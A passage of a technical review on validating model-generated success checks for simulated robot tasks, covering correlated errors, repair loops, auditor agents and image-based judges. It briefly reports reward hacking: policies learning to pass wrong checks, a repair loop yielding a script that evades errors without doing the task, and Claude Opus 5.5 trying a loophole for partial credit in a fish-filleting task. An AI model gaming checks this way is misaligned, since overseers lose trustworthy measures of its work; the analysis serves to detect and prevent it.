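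Requiring a condition to persist does not help when the wrong state is stable. In the calculation about random drops, the object comes to rest within 5 cm of the target and stays there, so waiting one second would not change the result. It also does not help when the condition is true from the start. The counter in *HolidayFactory 1.0* begins at zero, so it reaches K in the same way whether the condition already held when the episode began or the robot has just achieved it.

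How long a success condition should have to hold depends on the task. Requiring a long time suits a stack of blocks, which may take a while to fall, but it would reject correct attempts at hitting a ball. For tasks like that, *RobotWorld* counts separate hits during the episode.

### What learners have done with generated checks

Wan and colleagues argue that a check's errors tend to average out when it only filters data, but that in reinforcement learning one rare kind of false acceptance can make the check useless.

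There is good reason to expect this problem in robotics, but little direct evidence of it. Wan and colleagues, who surveyed papers up to early July 2026, warn that a policy trained on a final-state check can learn to pass it without doing the task. The demonstration they cite used language models on inductive-reasoning problems, and they note that no one had yet shown the pattern in robot policies.

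The closest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained policies with model-written success functions and evaluated them with human-written ones that were not available during training. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.83, but the generated functions, which the team calls "over-confident", tended to give higher rates.

The correlation does not show how large the difference was. If the generated function gave every policy a success rate exactly 20 percentage points too high, the correlation would still be 1. The difference may have arisen because the policies learned to exploit loopholes, or because the checks were loose enough to accept ordinary failed attempts. If the difference grew during training, that would suggest exploitation.

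Other results from the same study suggest that the quality of the check matters a great deal. Normally, GPT-4o writes eight versions of the task code and picks one, partly by reviewing the success function. Without this selection, the average success rate on three tasks, measured by the human-written success functions, fell from 87% to 57%. The drop could come partly from checks that rewarded the wrong behavior and partly from checks that hardly ever gave a reward.

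One result for the Eureka method shows how hard it is to tell whether a policy learned to pass a wrong check or training failed for another reason. In one comparison, Eureka had to use a model-written success function based only on text. When the task was to tip an object over, its average score over three runs was 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Since scores range from 0 to 1, two runs must have succeeded essentially every time and the third never. The third policy may have learned to pass a wrong check, but its training could also have failed for an unrelated reason.

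### The missing rate

None of these studies reports how often a generated check passes for an idle or randomly moving robot. Six evaluations initially failed the tests in *HolidayFactory 1.0*, but that total covers every kind of rejection, including invalid definitions, so it does not give this rate.

Ye and colleagues report that before selection, 25% of GPT-4o's task programs for three tasks did not run, and another 15% ran but scored zero. After selection, the figures were 13% and 7%. A zero score could come from a check that passes too easily for the policy to learn anything, a check that never passes, or a poor reward function.

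*SEES* already runs each generated check on all the states it restores, so counting the states it drops would take almost no extra work. A person could then inspect a sample of the dropped states to see whether the sub-task was really complete. This would give a first estimate of how often a generated check is wrongly true at the start, but it would miss checks that pass only after a nudge.

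## Whether wrong checks go with wrong tasks

Many pipelines keep a generated task only if a solver can make its success check pass. This test works well if the solution and the check are wrong on different tasks, because the check then fails and the pipeline discards the task. If they tend to be wrong on the same tasks, the pipeline keeps tasks it should discard. The test's value therefore depends on how strongly the two kinds of error are correlated, as well as on how common each one is.

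### What correlation does to an admission test

Call a task wrong if its scene, or the solution written for it, does not fit the instruction. Call a check wrong if it tests for something other than what the instruction asks. Let p be the share of wrong tasks, q the share of wrong checks, and r the correlation between the two errors. At r = 0, a wrong task is no more likely than a sound one to have a wrong check. The share of tasks with both errors is

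P(both wrong) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess due to correlation.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tasks, with p = q = 0.2, and the pipeline keeps a task when its solution and check agree. Suppose also that a wrong solution always agrees with a wrong check.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
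| Only the task wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Only the check wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Tasks kept | 680 | 840 |
| Share of kept tasks that are wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% |

The model makes 200 errors of each kind in both columns. When the errors are correlated, more tasks pass and more of the passing tasks are bad, so a developer who saw only the pass rates would probably prefer the worse pipeline.

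Two wrong parts do not always agree. If the instruction is to put a mug on the left shelf, the solution might use the right shelf while the check tests for the top one, and the pipeline would discard the task. Errors that coincide by chance will often conflict in this way, whereas two parts built on the same misreading will agree. If only one in ten of the chance overlaps agree, 4 bad tasks survive at r = 0 instead of 40, or 0.6% of those kept. At r = 0.5, the 80 extra overlaps still agree if they come from shared misreadings, so 84 bad tasks survive, or 10.4% of those kept. Assuming that two wrong parts always agree therefore understates how much correlation increases the share of bad tasks.

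Realistic values of p and q are hard to find. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) attributes failures in 12% of executed tasks to the design of the task. In the *SEES* comparison, 28% of model-written checks disagreed with the official one in at least one episode. With p = 0.12 and q = 0.28, the formula gives 5.0% bad tasks among those kept at r = 0 and 13.1% at r = 0.5, close to the first example. But the two rates come from different systems, and the 12% is based on diagnoses of failed runs, not confirmed faults. It also almost necessarily leaves out shared errors, because a run in which the solution and the check shared a misreading would have counted as a success and not been diagnosed.

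### One misreading in several places

The simplest source of correlation between wrong tasks and wrong checks is a mistake the model makes before it writes any code. RoboPlayground, the block-arranging system from Wang and colleagues, first translates the user's description into a fixed form with the objects, goal conditions and starting arrangement. A language model then expands the form into a written specification and turns that into code for both the scene and the success check, so any misreading in the form affects both.

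One of the system's test cases is to align blocks in a color gradient from left to right. If a user facing the robot meant their own left but the form used the robot's left, the finished row and the check would both be mirrored, so the check would pass. Some systems tie the parts together even more closely. GenSim's oracle and check read the same goal entry. Li and colleagues describe a system called GRS, in which the model writes a test suite alongside each simulated task and revises the two together.

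Some of this comes from the instruction's wording rather than from having a single author. "Left" is ambiguous, so a second model or a person could easily make the same choice. Having a different author write the check would remove the first author's own mistakes but not those caused by ambiguous wording.

### Repairs that fit the check to the task

RoboPlayground tests each success check on a scene where the task is already complete. The model writes code that places the objects in the goal configuration, and the simulator runs for 50 steps without robot action so that they settle. The check must then return true. Over another 50 steps, no object may drift more than 1 cm, and a vertical shift of more than 2 cm counts as a collapse.

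This goal-state test catches checks that never pass, which an idle test cannot catch. But the same model writes the goal configuration and the check, so a pass shows only that the two agree, and neither may fit the instruction.

If the test fails, the program sends the error to a specialized repair agent. The repair can move objects, relax a geometric constraint or rewrite part of the success check. The system allows up to five rounds, with up to three attempts per agent, and shows the agents which earlier fixes failed.

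Suppose the instruction is to spell "ROBOT" and the goal-state code places the letters in reverse. A correct check then returns false. The repair agent can fix the letter order in the goal-state code, or it can reverse the order that the check requires. Either change makes the check return true, but only the first leaves a correct task.

In the first worked example, at r = 0, 320 of the 1,000 tasks have exactly one wrong part, and the admission test rejects them all. Suppose a repair loop instead makes the two parts agree in all 320 and leaves the other tasks alone, so that all 1,000 are kept. If the agent always fixes the wrong part, only the original 40 bad tasks remain, or 4%. If it chooses which part to change at random, another 160 become bad, for a total of 20%. To do no worse than the 5.9% without repair, it must fix the wrong part about 94% of the time. A capable model that rereads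 the instruction should do far better than chance, but 94% is a demanding target, and the goal-state test doesn't show whether the loop meets it.

The system makes some repairs before it writes any code. If a requested arrangement looks infeasible, it can propose fewer labels, a different ordering pattern, or a version with only the spatial requirements. If a user wanted a tower in alphabetical order and the system dropped the ordering, neither the goal nor the check would include it. A later step searches the check for impossible relations, such as three blocks that each support the next in a circle, and a repair agent can reorder or remove them.

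RoboPlayground's results do not show how often repairs cause this kind of damage. Validation greatly increased the share of tasks that passed the goal-state test but barely changed the alignment score. Only 12% of the unvalidated tasks could run for ten steps without crashing, so crashes account for nearly all their failures. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what repairs did to checks that already ran, including whether they made the parts of a task agree without bringing the check closer to the instruction.

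Li and colleagues describe a clearer example from laboratory automation, in which a pipeline by Inagaki and colleagues fed errors from a liquid-handling robot's simulator back to GPT-4 for up to five rounds. For one long protocol, the script that finally ran without errors had only worked around them and did not perform the instructed operations. This is a single case with an older model, but it shows that a repair loop can produce a script that passes the test without doing the task.

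### Selection towards lax checks

An admission test that admits only tasks the solver passes can also increase the share of bad checks. Suppose 10% of checks are lax and pass every attempt, the other 90% are accurate, and the solver succeeds on 30% of the tasks with accurate checks. Out of 1,000 tasks, the test admits all 100 with lax checks and 270 of the other 900. Tasks with lax checks then make up 100 of the 370 admitted, or 27%.

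The share of accepted tasks with lax checks depends heavily on how often the solver succeeds. If 10% of all checks are lax, they make up 11% of the accepted ones when the solver succeeds on 90% of the sound tasks, but 53% when it succeeds on only 10%. Accepting tasks because a solver passes them is therefore least reliable for the new and difficult tasks that developers most want to add.

The pass rate does not reveal the problem. In the example, 37% of tasks pass, the same rate as for a solver that actually completed 37% of a flawless set. In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks*, the robot completed about 38% of the executed tasks by the system's own criteria. That rate could occur with accurate checks throughout or with a moderate share of lax ones.

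Selection can even create a correlation where there was none. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 scenes are broken, for example because a drawer is jammed, independently of which checks are lax. No solver can complete a broken task, so the only broken tasks that pass are the 20 with lax checks. The accepted set also contains 80 sound scenes with lax checks and 216 tasks that the solver really completed. The correlation between broken scenes and lax checks is r = 0 across all 1,000 tasks but about 0.38 among the 316 accepted ones, where every broken scene has a lax check, compared with 27% of the sound scenes.

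A value of r measured on a published collection of tasks therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and the filter. Separating their effects requires the rejected tasks, which developers rarely release.

### The evidence on robot tasks

No one appears to have measured r directly for generated robot tasks. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that a model that writes both a task and its check can misread both in the same way. They list independent checks as an open problem and suggest applying human-written ones to a sample of accepted tasks. This would estimate how many bad tasks a pipeline accepts, which is arguably the figure developers need most. It would not give r, because the sample would leave out rejected tasks.

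A result on automatic planning, which Li and colleagues also cite, shows that a solver may filter out few wrong problems. In the Planetarium benchmark, a language model translates a description into a planning problem, which is a file with the objects, the starting state and the goal. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote without being given examples, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% were correct. If all the correct problems were solvable, about 74% of the solvable ones were wrong.

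The planner takes its goal from the file, so it will solve for a wrong goal, much as GenSim's oracle does. Current models probably write far more of these files correctly, but the filter has the same weakness whatever the model's age, because a file can be solvable without matching the original description. These two percentages also give no estimate of r, because they do not separate mistakes in the starting state from mistakes in the goal.

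### Independently written programs

Software engineers have studied correlated errors for much longer. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Majority voting makes the system much more reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on radar points and a set of parameters. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures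 were independent. The team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric computations.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

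A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. A vote fails only if at least two of the three versions do, so these averages imply that when one randomly chosen version fails, a second fails on the same input between 11% and 34% of the time. If their failures were independent, this would happen at most about 0.04% of the time. Voting still helped a great deal, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures.

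*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered more varied programs, written by 12 models for 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Manual inspection showed that even programs that failed in different patterns often had the same underlying fault.

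These findings apply only partly to robot tasks. The programs in both experiments do the same job, so two programmers can make the same mistake in the same formula. A robot task's solution and its check do different jobs. For example, a motion planner that carries a block to a shelf shares few formulas with a function that compares two positions, so coding mistakes should overlap less. The findings about misread specifications apply much better, and misreadings may be an even bigger problem for robot tasks than in the experiments. The interceptor specification is detailed and came with 15 worked inputs and outputs, and Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because they are unambiguous, whereas a robot instruction is often one sentence.

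### Models that make the same mistakes

Studies of question answering show that different models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. Agreement was stronger between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

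Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, which makes agreement easier. A robot task can go wrong in many more ways, so 87% is probably too high for the chance that two wrong parts agree. But these studies compared different models, and the parts of a robot task often come from the same model, or even the same response, which could make agreement more likely. The same concern applies to auditors that use the same model as the task's author, as in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), where every agent is an instance of Claude Opus 5.5.

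The finding about accurate models matters because r does not necessarily fall as models improve. Suppose p and q both fall from 20% to 5%. With independent errors, 0.3% of the tasks that pass the admission test from the first example would be bad. At r = 0.5, 2.8% would be bad, ten times as many. At the original error rates, the same correlation multiplied the share of bad tasks by only about 2.4. As models improve, there are fewer bad tasks overall, but shared errors account for a larger proportion of those that remain.

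Some published correlations should not go into the formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the models seem unusually alike. But forecast errors vary in size, and they come partly from events turning out unexpectedly, which affects every forecaster. A success check is either right or wrong about an instruction, and no unexpected outcome is involved. The forecast correlations are therefore no reason to expect the same r for robot tasks.

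### Tests that copy the code

Research on software tests is closer to the case where a model writes a check for its own task. A test needs an expected result, which a model can take from the requirement or from the code. If the model takes it from faulty code, the test passes despite the fault.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model to judge whether test assertions were correct. The model was less accurate at recognizing correct assertions when the code it saw contained a bug. In one example, it rejected an assertion because it had taken the expected return value, −2, from the implementation. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which tests that models wrote from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

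*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests* also points out that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it. So a developer who judges tests by whether they pass will favor such tests, just as an admission test favors a check that accepts a wrong solution.

How far this applies to a robot pipeline depends on what is in the model's context when it writes the check. RoboGen generates its sub-steps, rewards and checks in a single response, so an early misreading is still in context when the model writes the later parts. AnyTask, another task-generating pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, has the model write the success check before the rest of the task code. This prevents the check from copying a mistake from that code, but the scripted solution can still copy one from the check, and the two would still agree.

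Together, these studies make r = 0 very implausible when one model writes both parts with everything in view. They do not support any particular value, and the worked example uses 0.5 only because it is a round number.

### Reasons to expect less sharing

A check can be much easier to write than a solution. Code can tell whether a drawer is closed by reading one joint position, but a robot closing the drawer has to reach the handle, avoid obstacles and push in the right direction. Ha and colleagues saw this difference in their mailbox task, where the failures came from the robot's motions rather than the generated checks.

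Only a misreading of the instruction can put the same error in both the task and its check. If the robot makes a motion error, such as dropping the mug, an accurate check rejects the attempt, however unclear the instruction was.

Suppose again that p = q = 0.2, and that one quarter of the wrong tasks result from misreadings that also appear in the check. Then 50 of every 1,000 tasks have a shared error. The remaining 150 errors of each kind fall independently among the other 950 tasks, so about 24 more tasks have both errors. The correlation is then about 0.21. If two wrong parts always agree, as in the first example, 9.9% of the accepted tasks are bad. This lies between the two columns of the first table, so even a modest share of misreadings has a noticeable effect.

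Hiding the code from the model that writes the check may also help. For *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and described the intended behavior for each in words. Five language models then wrote tests from the descriptions without seeing any code. Their tests agreed more closely with the requirement than with the software under test, though results varied a lot between bugs and models. This is encouraging, but there were only ten bugs, and Ma wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty and corrected code. The requirements therefore described precisely the behavior that had gone wrong, whereas a robot instruction rarely addresses the point that a model will misread.

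PyRUA-DataFarm, which Li and colleagues also describe, applies this kind of separation to robot tasks. One role writes the success check, and the system freezes it before another role writes the program that performs the task. Repairs therefore cannot loosen the check to fit the program. The program must then pass on starting states that were unavailable during its development, and a separate reviewer examines every recorded episode. On five real two-armed tasks, policies trained on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human-operated demonstrations. The checks were evidently good enough to produce useful data, but the result does not show how much the separation contributed. Even with the separation, the two roles can misread the instruction in the same way if they use the same model.

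Documented simulator functions should also reduce errors, because the model no longer has to guess what a joint value or a contact means. But if the documentation is wrong and both the solution and the check rely on it, they will share the mistake.

Changing only the wording of a prompt looks less promising. Nogueira and colleagues found that the benefit of voting depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or the prompting strategy. They prompted for the same program every time, so they did not test hiding the task code from the model that writes the check. Still, their result suggests that the same model, given a second prompt, will often repeat its first misreading.

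### An experiment that would estimate r

To measure r, people would have to label tasks and checks separately, before any admission test. They could first write 400 instructions, each with a note on what counts as done. For every instruction, two models, A and B, would each write a scene and a solution and, in a separate session, a success check. Each task could then be paired with either model's check, giving four pairings from one set of labels. Both models would have to use a fixed list of object names so that one model's check could run in the other's scene.

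One group would judge whether each scene and solution fits the instruction, without seeing the check. Another group would test each check on states that people had built from the instruction, including finished tasks, unfinished tasks and near misses. The groups should be separate because someone who labeled both parts and misread the instruction would mark both wrong, making r too high. With two models, two parts and 400 instructions, there would be 1,600 items to label, and some would be labeled twice to measure disagreement.

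If b is the share of tasks with both parts wrong, rearranging the formula gives

r = (b − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose 80 of A's 400 tasks are wrong, 80 of its checks are wrong, and 40 instructions have both errors. Then p = q = 0.2, b = 0.1 and r = 0.375. The standard error of r with 400 instructions is roughly 0.05, so r would be easy to distinguish from zero.

Pairing one model's tasks with another model's checks shows how much of the correlation comes from shared authorship. If r is 0.5 when the same model writes the task and the check, and 0.2 when different models write them, having a different model write the check would remove more than half of the correlation. The remaining 0.2 could come from unclear instructions, from misreadings that both models tend to make, or from some tasks being harder than others.

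Differences in difficulty alone can raise r. Suppose half the instructions are easy, with errors in 5% of each part, and half are hard, with errors in 35%. If the errors are independent within each half, r is still 0.14 over the whole set. Calculating r separately for easy and hard instructions would reduce this effect. Nogueira and colleagues took a similar precaution by analyzing ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

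The labelers should also record whether two wrong parts are wrong in the same way, since they pass an agreement test only if they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure for question answering. The measure is the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the first worked example, where two wrong parts always agree, this is 40/360 (11%) at r = 0 and 120/280 (43%) at r = 0.5.

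Two additions would separate the other possible causes. To measure copying, the same model would write some checks with the task code in view and others without it. To measure the effect of repair, a repair loop would run on the labeled pairs, and people would relabel whatever it changed. If the share of bad tasks among those accepted rose after repair, the loop would be fitting checks to wrong tasks, or tasks to wrong checks, more often than it was correcting them.

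## Testing a check independently of its author

A second test of a success check helps only if it does not repeat the author's misreading of the instruction. The same model often repeats the misreading even with a new prompt. A different model, or a judge that uses images instead of simulator state, is more independent but makes different mistakes. Human reviewers are the most independent, but their time is the most expensive.

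### Six auditors from one model

In the pipeline from *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, one agent writes a task's instruction, starting scene and success check, and six other agents audit them. Each auditor judges one criterion: whether the job is realistic, whether the scene suits it, whether the check is correct, whether a robot could do the task, whether partial rewards reflect real progress, or whether the difficulty is right. The first agent revises the task in response to their reports, and new auditors examine the result, for at most three rounds. The team used this process to build RoboWorld, a set of 200 tasks, ranging from pouring wine to driving a forklift, in 25 simulations.

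Every check must be a deterministic function of the physical state, with no image-based judge. The same states therefore always produce the same verdict, and anyone can replay a disputed attempt. A deterministic check can still be wrong, so the criterion also rules out checks that accept failures or reject successes. In the team's example, the task is to put a ball in a cup. The check must not accept a cup placed over the ball, and it must not require the ball to rest at the exact center of the cup unless the instruction asks for that.

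The auditors ran each check on states built for the purpose, such as an untouched scene or a half-finished job, and often found several faults in one check. In a labeling simulation, the checks rejected valid work when the labeled part had moved 60 mm, because they applied a 50 mm limit that was not in the instruction. The football check counted goals just inside a post as misses. In barcode scanning, an untouched shelf earned a higher partial reward than a partly scanned one, because most of the conditions tested only that nothing had gone wrong. The team does not report how many faults it found in total or estimate how many remained after the last round.

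An auditor can find these faults even if it reads the instruction the same way the author did, since a ball between the posts is a goal on any reading. Misreadings are harder to find because all the agents are instances of Claude Opus 5.5. They differ only in their prompts, and they share a written memory of lessons from earlier simulations.

The team also deliberately leaves standards of ordinary workmanship out of the instructions. For example, the labeling check limits the air trapped under a label to 20 mm², although an instruction need not mention bubbles. The auditor must therefore decide which unstated conditions any competent worker would respect and which are arbitrary, like the 50 mm limit. If the same model writes and audits a check, it will tend to make the same judgment in both roles. The auditor has less to decide when the instruction states its own tolerance, as in a wine-pouring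 task that asks for 150 mL and gives the accepted range as 135 to 165 mL.

A similar group of auditors, who examine the simulations before anyone writes tasks for them, missed at least one basic fault. The team found colliders, the shapes a simulator uses to detect contact, that appeared in the pictures but had no physical effect.

### States that a check must reject

For ten of the 25 simulations, the team also reports the number of adversarial test cases, which are states built so that a correct check must reject them. The counts range from 11 for handling syringes to 76 for rinsing dishes and total 253.

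These cases test only for false acceptance, so a check that always returned false would pass all 253. The labeling simulation has 20 of them, but none could have revealed the 50 mm limit, because that limit caused false rejections. Football has no listed cases, and the fault its auditors found was also a false rejection. A matching set of states that the check must accept, such as balls that cross the goal line close to each post, would cover this gap.

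Robots that attempt the tasks can provide unplanned test cases. In a fish-filleting task, the bones had to end up in a separate pan from the fillets. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the check would look only for the bones, so it put the whole uncut fish in that pan to try for partial credit. The check measured the fillet meat in the pan and gave no reward. This result counts in the check's favor, but the same model wrote the check, so the loopholes it tries as a solver may be the ones it had already closed.

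### Too few successes to test the checks

Evaluations of frontier models provide little evidence about whether RoboWorld's checks accept good work. In the main evaluation, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of the 25 test tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average reward of 0.06 out of 1, but it earned nothing on 16 of the tasks. In an easier set of 25 tasks, 11 were completed by at least one model. The checks for the other 14 and for all the test tasks accepted no attempt in the evaluation.

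A task whose check can never pass looks the same as a very hard task. The pipeline measures difficulty by how often Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 succeed, and it deliberately includes tasks on which each model has a success rate of zero. A task with a broken check could easily end up among them.

The evidence that the tasks are solvable comes from assisted demonstrations, in which the simulator may apply "phantom" forces that no robot produces. In a task of copying a drawing onto a whiteboard, the robot's hand holds a marker against the board, a phantom force pulls off the cap, and another presses the markers along all 34 strokes. This shows that each interaction is possible, but not that a robot could perform them in sequence or that the check would accept the result. The 34 strokes should leave a complete drawing on the board, so running the check on it would be an easy additional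 test. Other demonstrations may stop at single interactions and leave no finished state to test.

The checks for two tasks with a gift box have much better support. Programs that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote with access to the simulator state passed them from 96.7% of 2,048 starting arrangements, so the checks can be passed. Because the same model wrote both the programs and the checks, someone would still need to watch a sample of the attempts to rule out a shared error.

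### Judging the picture instead of the state

A judge that looks at images uses evidence that the check's code does not. In *V-CAGE*, Liu, Wang and Ye (2026) used such a judge to find runs in which generated code finishes without an error but the robot misses the goal, for example because an object slips from the gripper. They call these runs "silent failures". Song and colleagues use the same term for false rejections, the opposite error.

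In *V-CAGE*, the language model Pangu splits an instruction such as "get ready for work" into subtasks, and the robot attempts each with a ready-made motion. After each subtask, Gemini 3 receives an image of the scene and the subtask's description, and returns pass or fail. A failure ends the run, so the training data includes only runs in which every subtask passed.

Using one model to plan and another to judge removes some shared mistakes. But Gemini 3 compares the image with Pangu's description of the subtask, not with the original instruction. If that description named the wrong container and the robot put the object there, Gemini 3 would pass the subtask even though the robot hadn't followed the original instruction.

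Liu and colleagues trained policies on the filtered data and tested them on 35 tasks from RoboTwin. The average success rate was 64.58%, compared with 46.86% for policies trained on data from a simpler pipeline. That pipeline had no success check and kept every run that ended without a software error or a crash. It also lacked *V-CAGE*'s method for placing objects without overlap. The gain of 17.7 percentage points therefore combines the effects of better scenes and visual filtering, and does not measure how much an image-based judge would add to a generated success check. The team also did not measure how often Gemini 3's verdicts were right.

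### How reliable image-based judges are

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 image-based judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public datasets, two of them simulated. It scored each judge by balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77 both overall and on the simulated attempts.

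Accuracy depended heavily on what the judge had to see. The best result on one dataset was 0.95, but no judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact between parts. Whether a peg is fully inserted may be visible in only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues also found from Gemma-4-31B-it's reasoning that the model tended to answer "success" when the image was ambiguous. More reasoning did not fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning.

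An image-based judge is therefore likely to catch visible mistakes, such as when a loose check counts fruit lying beside a colander as inside it. It is much less useful for testing whether the robot has let go of an object or touched a bell, both of which are also hard to check in code. Because the judge tends to answer "success", it may approve the same doubtful cases that a loose check accepts.

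The detector from *I-FailSense* (2025) was 90% accurate on test data from the simulated environment it was trained on, but a version of it scored 0.50 across the datasets in *FailBench*, no better than guessing. All five judges built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The labels for the simulated attempts came from the simulator's hand-written success checks, which can also be faulty. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark and replaced samples whose labels were wrong or ambiguous, so wrong labels probably explain only a small part of the gap between 0.77 and a perfect score.

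To see what a judge of this quality could do for a generated check, suppose the check accepts 1,000 runs, of which 100 are failures. Suppose the judge is right about 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures.

| | Real successes | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the check accepts | 900 | 100 |
| Of these, runs the judge also accepts | 693 | 23 |
| Of these, runs the judge rejects | 207 | 77 |

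The share of failures falls from 10% to 3.2%, but the judge also discards 207 good runs. Only 27% of the judge's rejections are real failures, so a rejection is a reason to inspect the run but doesn't prove that the check is wrong. A more lenient judge might accept 90% of the successes and 36% of the failures, which also gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. It would discard only 90 good runs but let 36 failures through.

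*V-CAGE* filters every subtask, so the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct run grows with each step. If a judge accepted 77% of correct subtasks and its errors were independent, it would accept only 35% of flawless four-step runs. Gemini 3 may well do better on *V-CAGE*'s scenes, but it would have to be considerably more accurate than this to avoid discarding many correct runs.

### Whether a second judge helps

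Combining judges improved the results very little. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, at about three times the cost. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

The judges' errors overlap more than chance would predict. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it were both wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong. If balanced accuracy is treated as ordinary accuracy, they are both wrong on the same attempt about 11% of the time, whereas independent errors would give about 6%. This corresponds to r of about 0.2 in the formula for correlated errors. Some of the correlation probably comes from the images, because no judge can see a contact that the gripper hides from the camera.

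Cropping the image helped about as much as adding judges. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and had it mark the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. When the same model then judged only that region, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. In a simulator, a developer could go further and place a virtual camera next to the relevant contact.

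### A verifier trained on generated checks

In *Real-Time Verification of Embodied Reasoning for Generative Skill Acquisition*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a generated task would work before the robot spends time learning it. Their pipeline extends RoboGen's and adds a generated success check for the whole task. The model estimates the chance of success from the generated scene and subtasks, so the pipeline can choose the most promising version.

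To collect training data, the pipeline starts from several versions of a task, cuts each one off after a given subtask, and has the language model write new endings. The pipeline then runs the resulting versions in the simulator. A subtask gets a positive label if its own check and the check for the whole task both pass.

Yue and colleagues argue that checking every subtask removes the risk of rewarding a wrong step that happens to lead to a good outcome. This is true only if the generated checks are correct. In one version of a task called "Knock On Door", the robot grasps the door, moves it slightly, moves it back and lets go. If the checks tested only the position of the door and the gripper, they could give all these steps positive labels even though the robot never knocked.

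The verifier is only partly independent of the check's author. It is a separate model and learns from simulator outcomes rather than the author's opinion, but its labels come from the author's own checks. Because a lax check passes more often, the verifier may learn to favor subtasks with lax checks, much as an admission test does.

Yue and colleagues report that the verifier raised success rates by 24% on new tasks and by 36% on tasks the system had seen before. It also judged the generated material better than leading language models without this training. These substantial gains suggest that the verifier avoids many versions that would have failed. To show that it also avoids wrong checks, someone would need to judge the learned behavior without using the generated checks.

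### Looking at the rejected runs

Most of these methods focus on false acceptances. *V-CAGE*'s judge, for example, removes bad runs from the data but cannot recover a good run that a faulty check has discarded. Finding false rejections requires someone to look at the runs that the check rejected.

Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a system in which language models write programs that control robots. About a quarter of the failures involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. The figure is a share of failed episodes, not of all checks, and the robot may also have failed for other reasons. But it suggests that rejected runs are a good place to look for unstated requirements like the 50 mm limit.

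### What to report about a check

In their survey, Wan and colleagues find that researchers validate a verifier for robot policies by measuring its agreement with a fixed reference, the performance of a policy trained on it, or its behavior when someone searches for inputs it scores wrongly. Validation is often weaker for rules written by models. The survey describes these rules as either ranked by a task metric, as in Eureka, or tested only for whether they run.

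Each measure can miss a serious fault. Agreement depends on which states the reference set contains, so a check can match human labels on ordinary attempts and still wrongly accept a cup placed over a ball. A trained policy's performance depends on the scenes, the learning method and the amount of data as well as the check. *V-CAGE*'s results show that these effects are hard to separate. A search for wrong verdicts can find a loophole that no ordinary attempt would reach, but it does not show how often the loophole matters in practice.

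A useful report on a generated check would therefore include all three tests. For agreement, it would give the false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate and the number of tasks. For the trained policy, it would report success as measured by something other than the generated check. For the search, it would say how many states the testers tried, and would include both states the check must accept and states it must reject. It should also name the model or people behind each test, because 20 test cases from the check's own author are weaker evidence than 20 from someone else.

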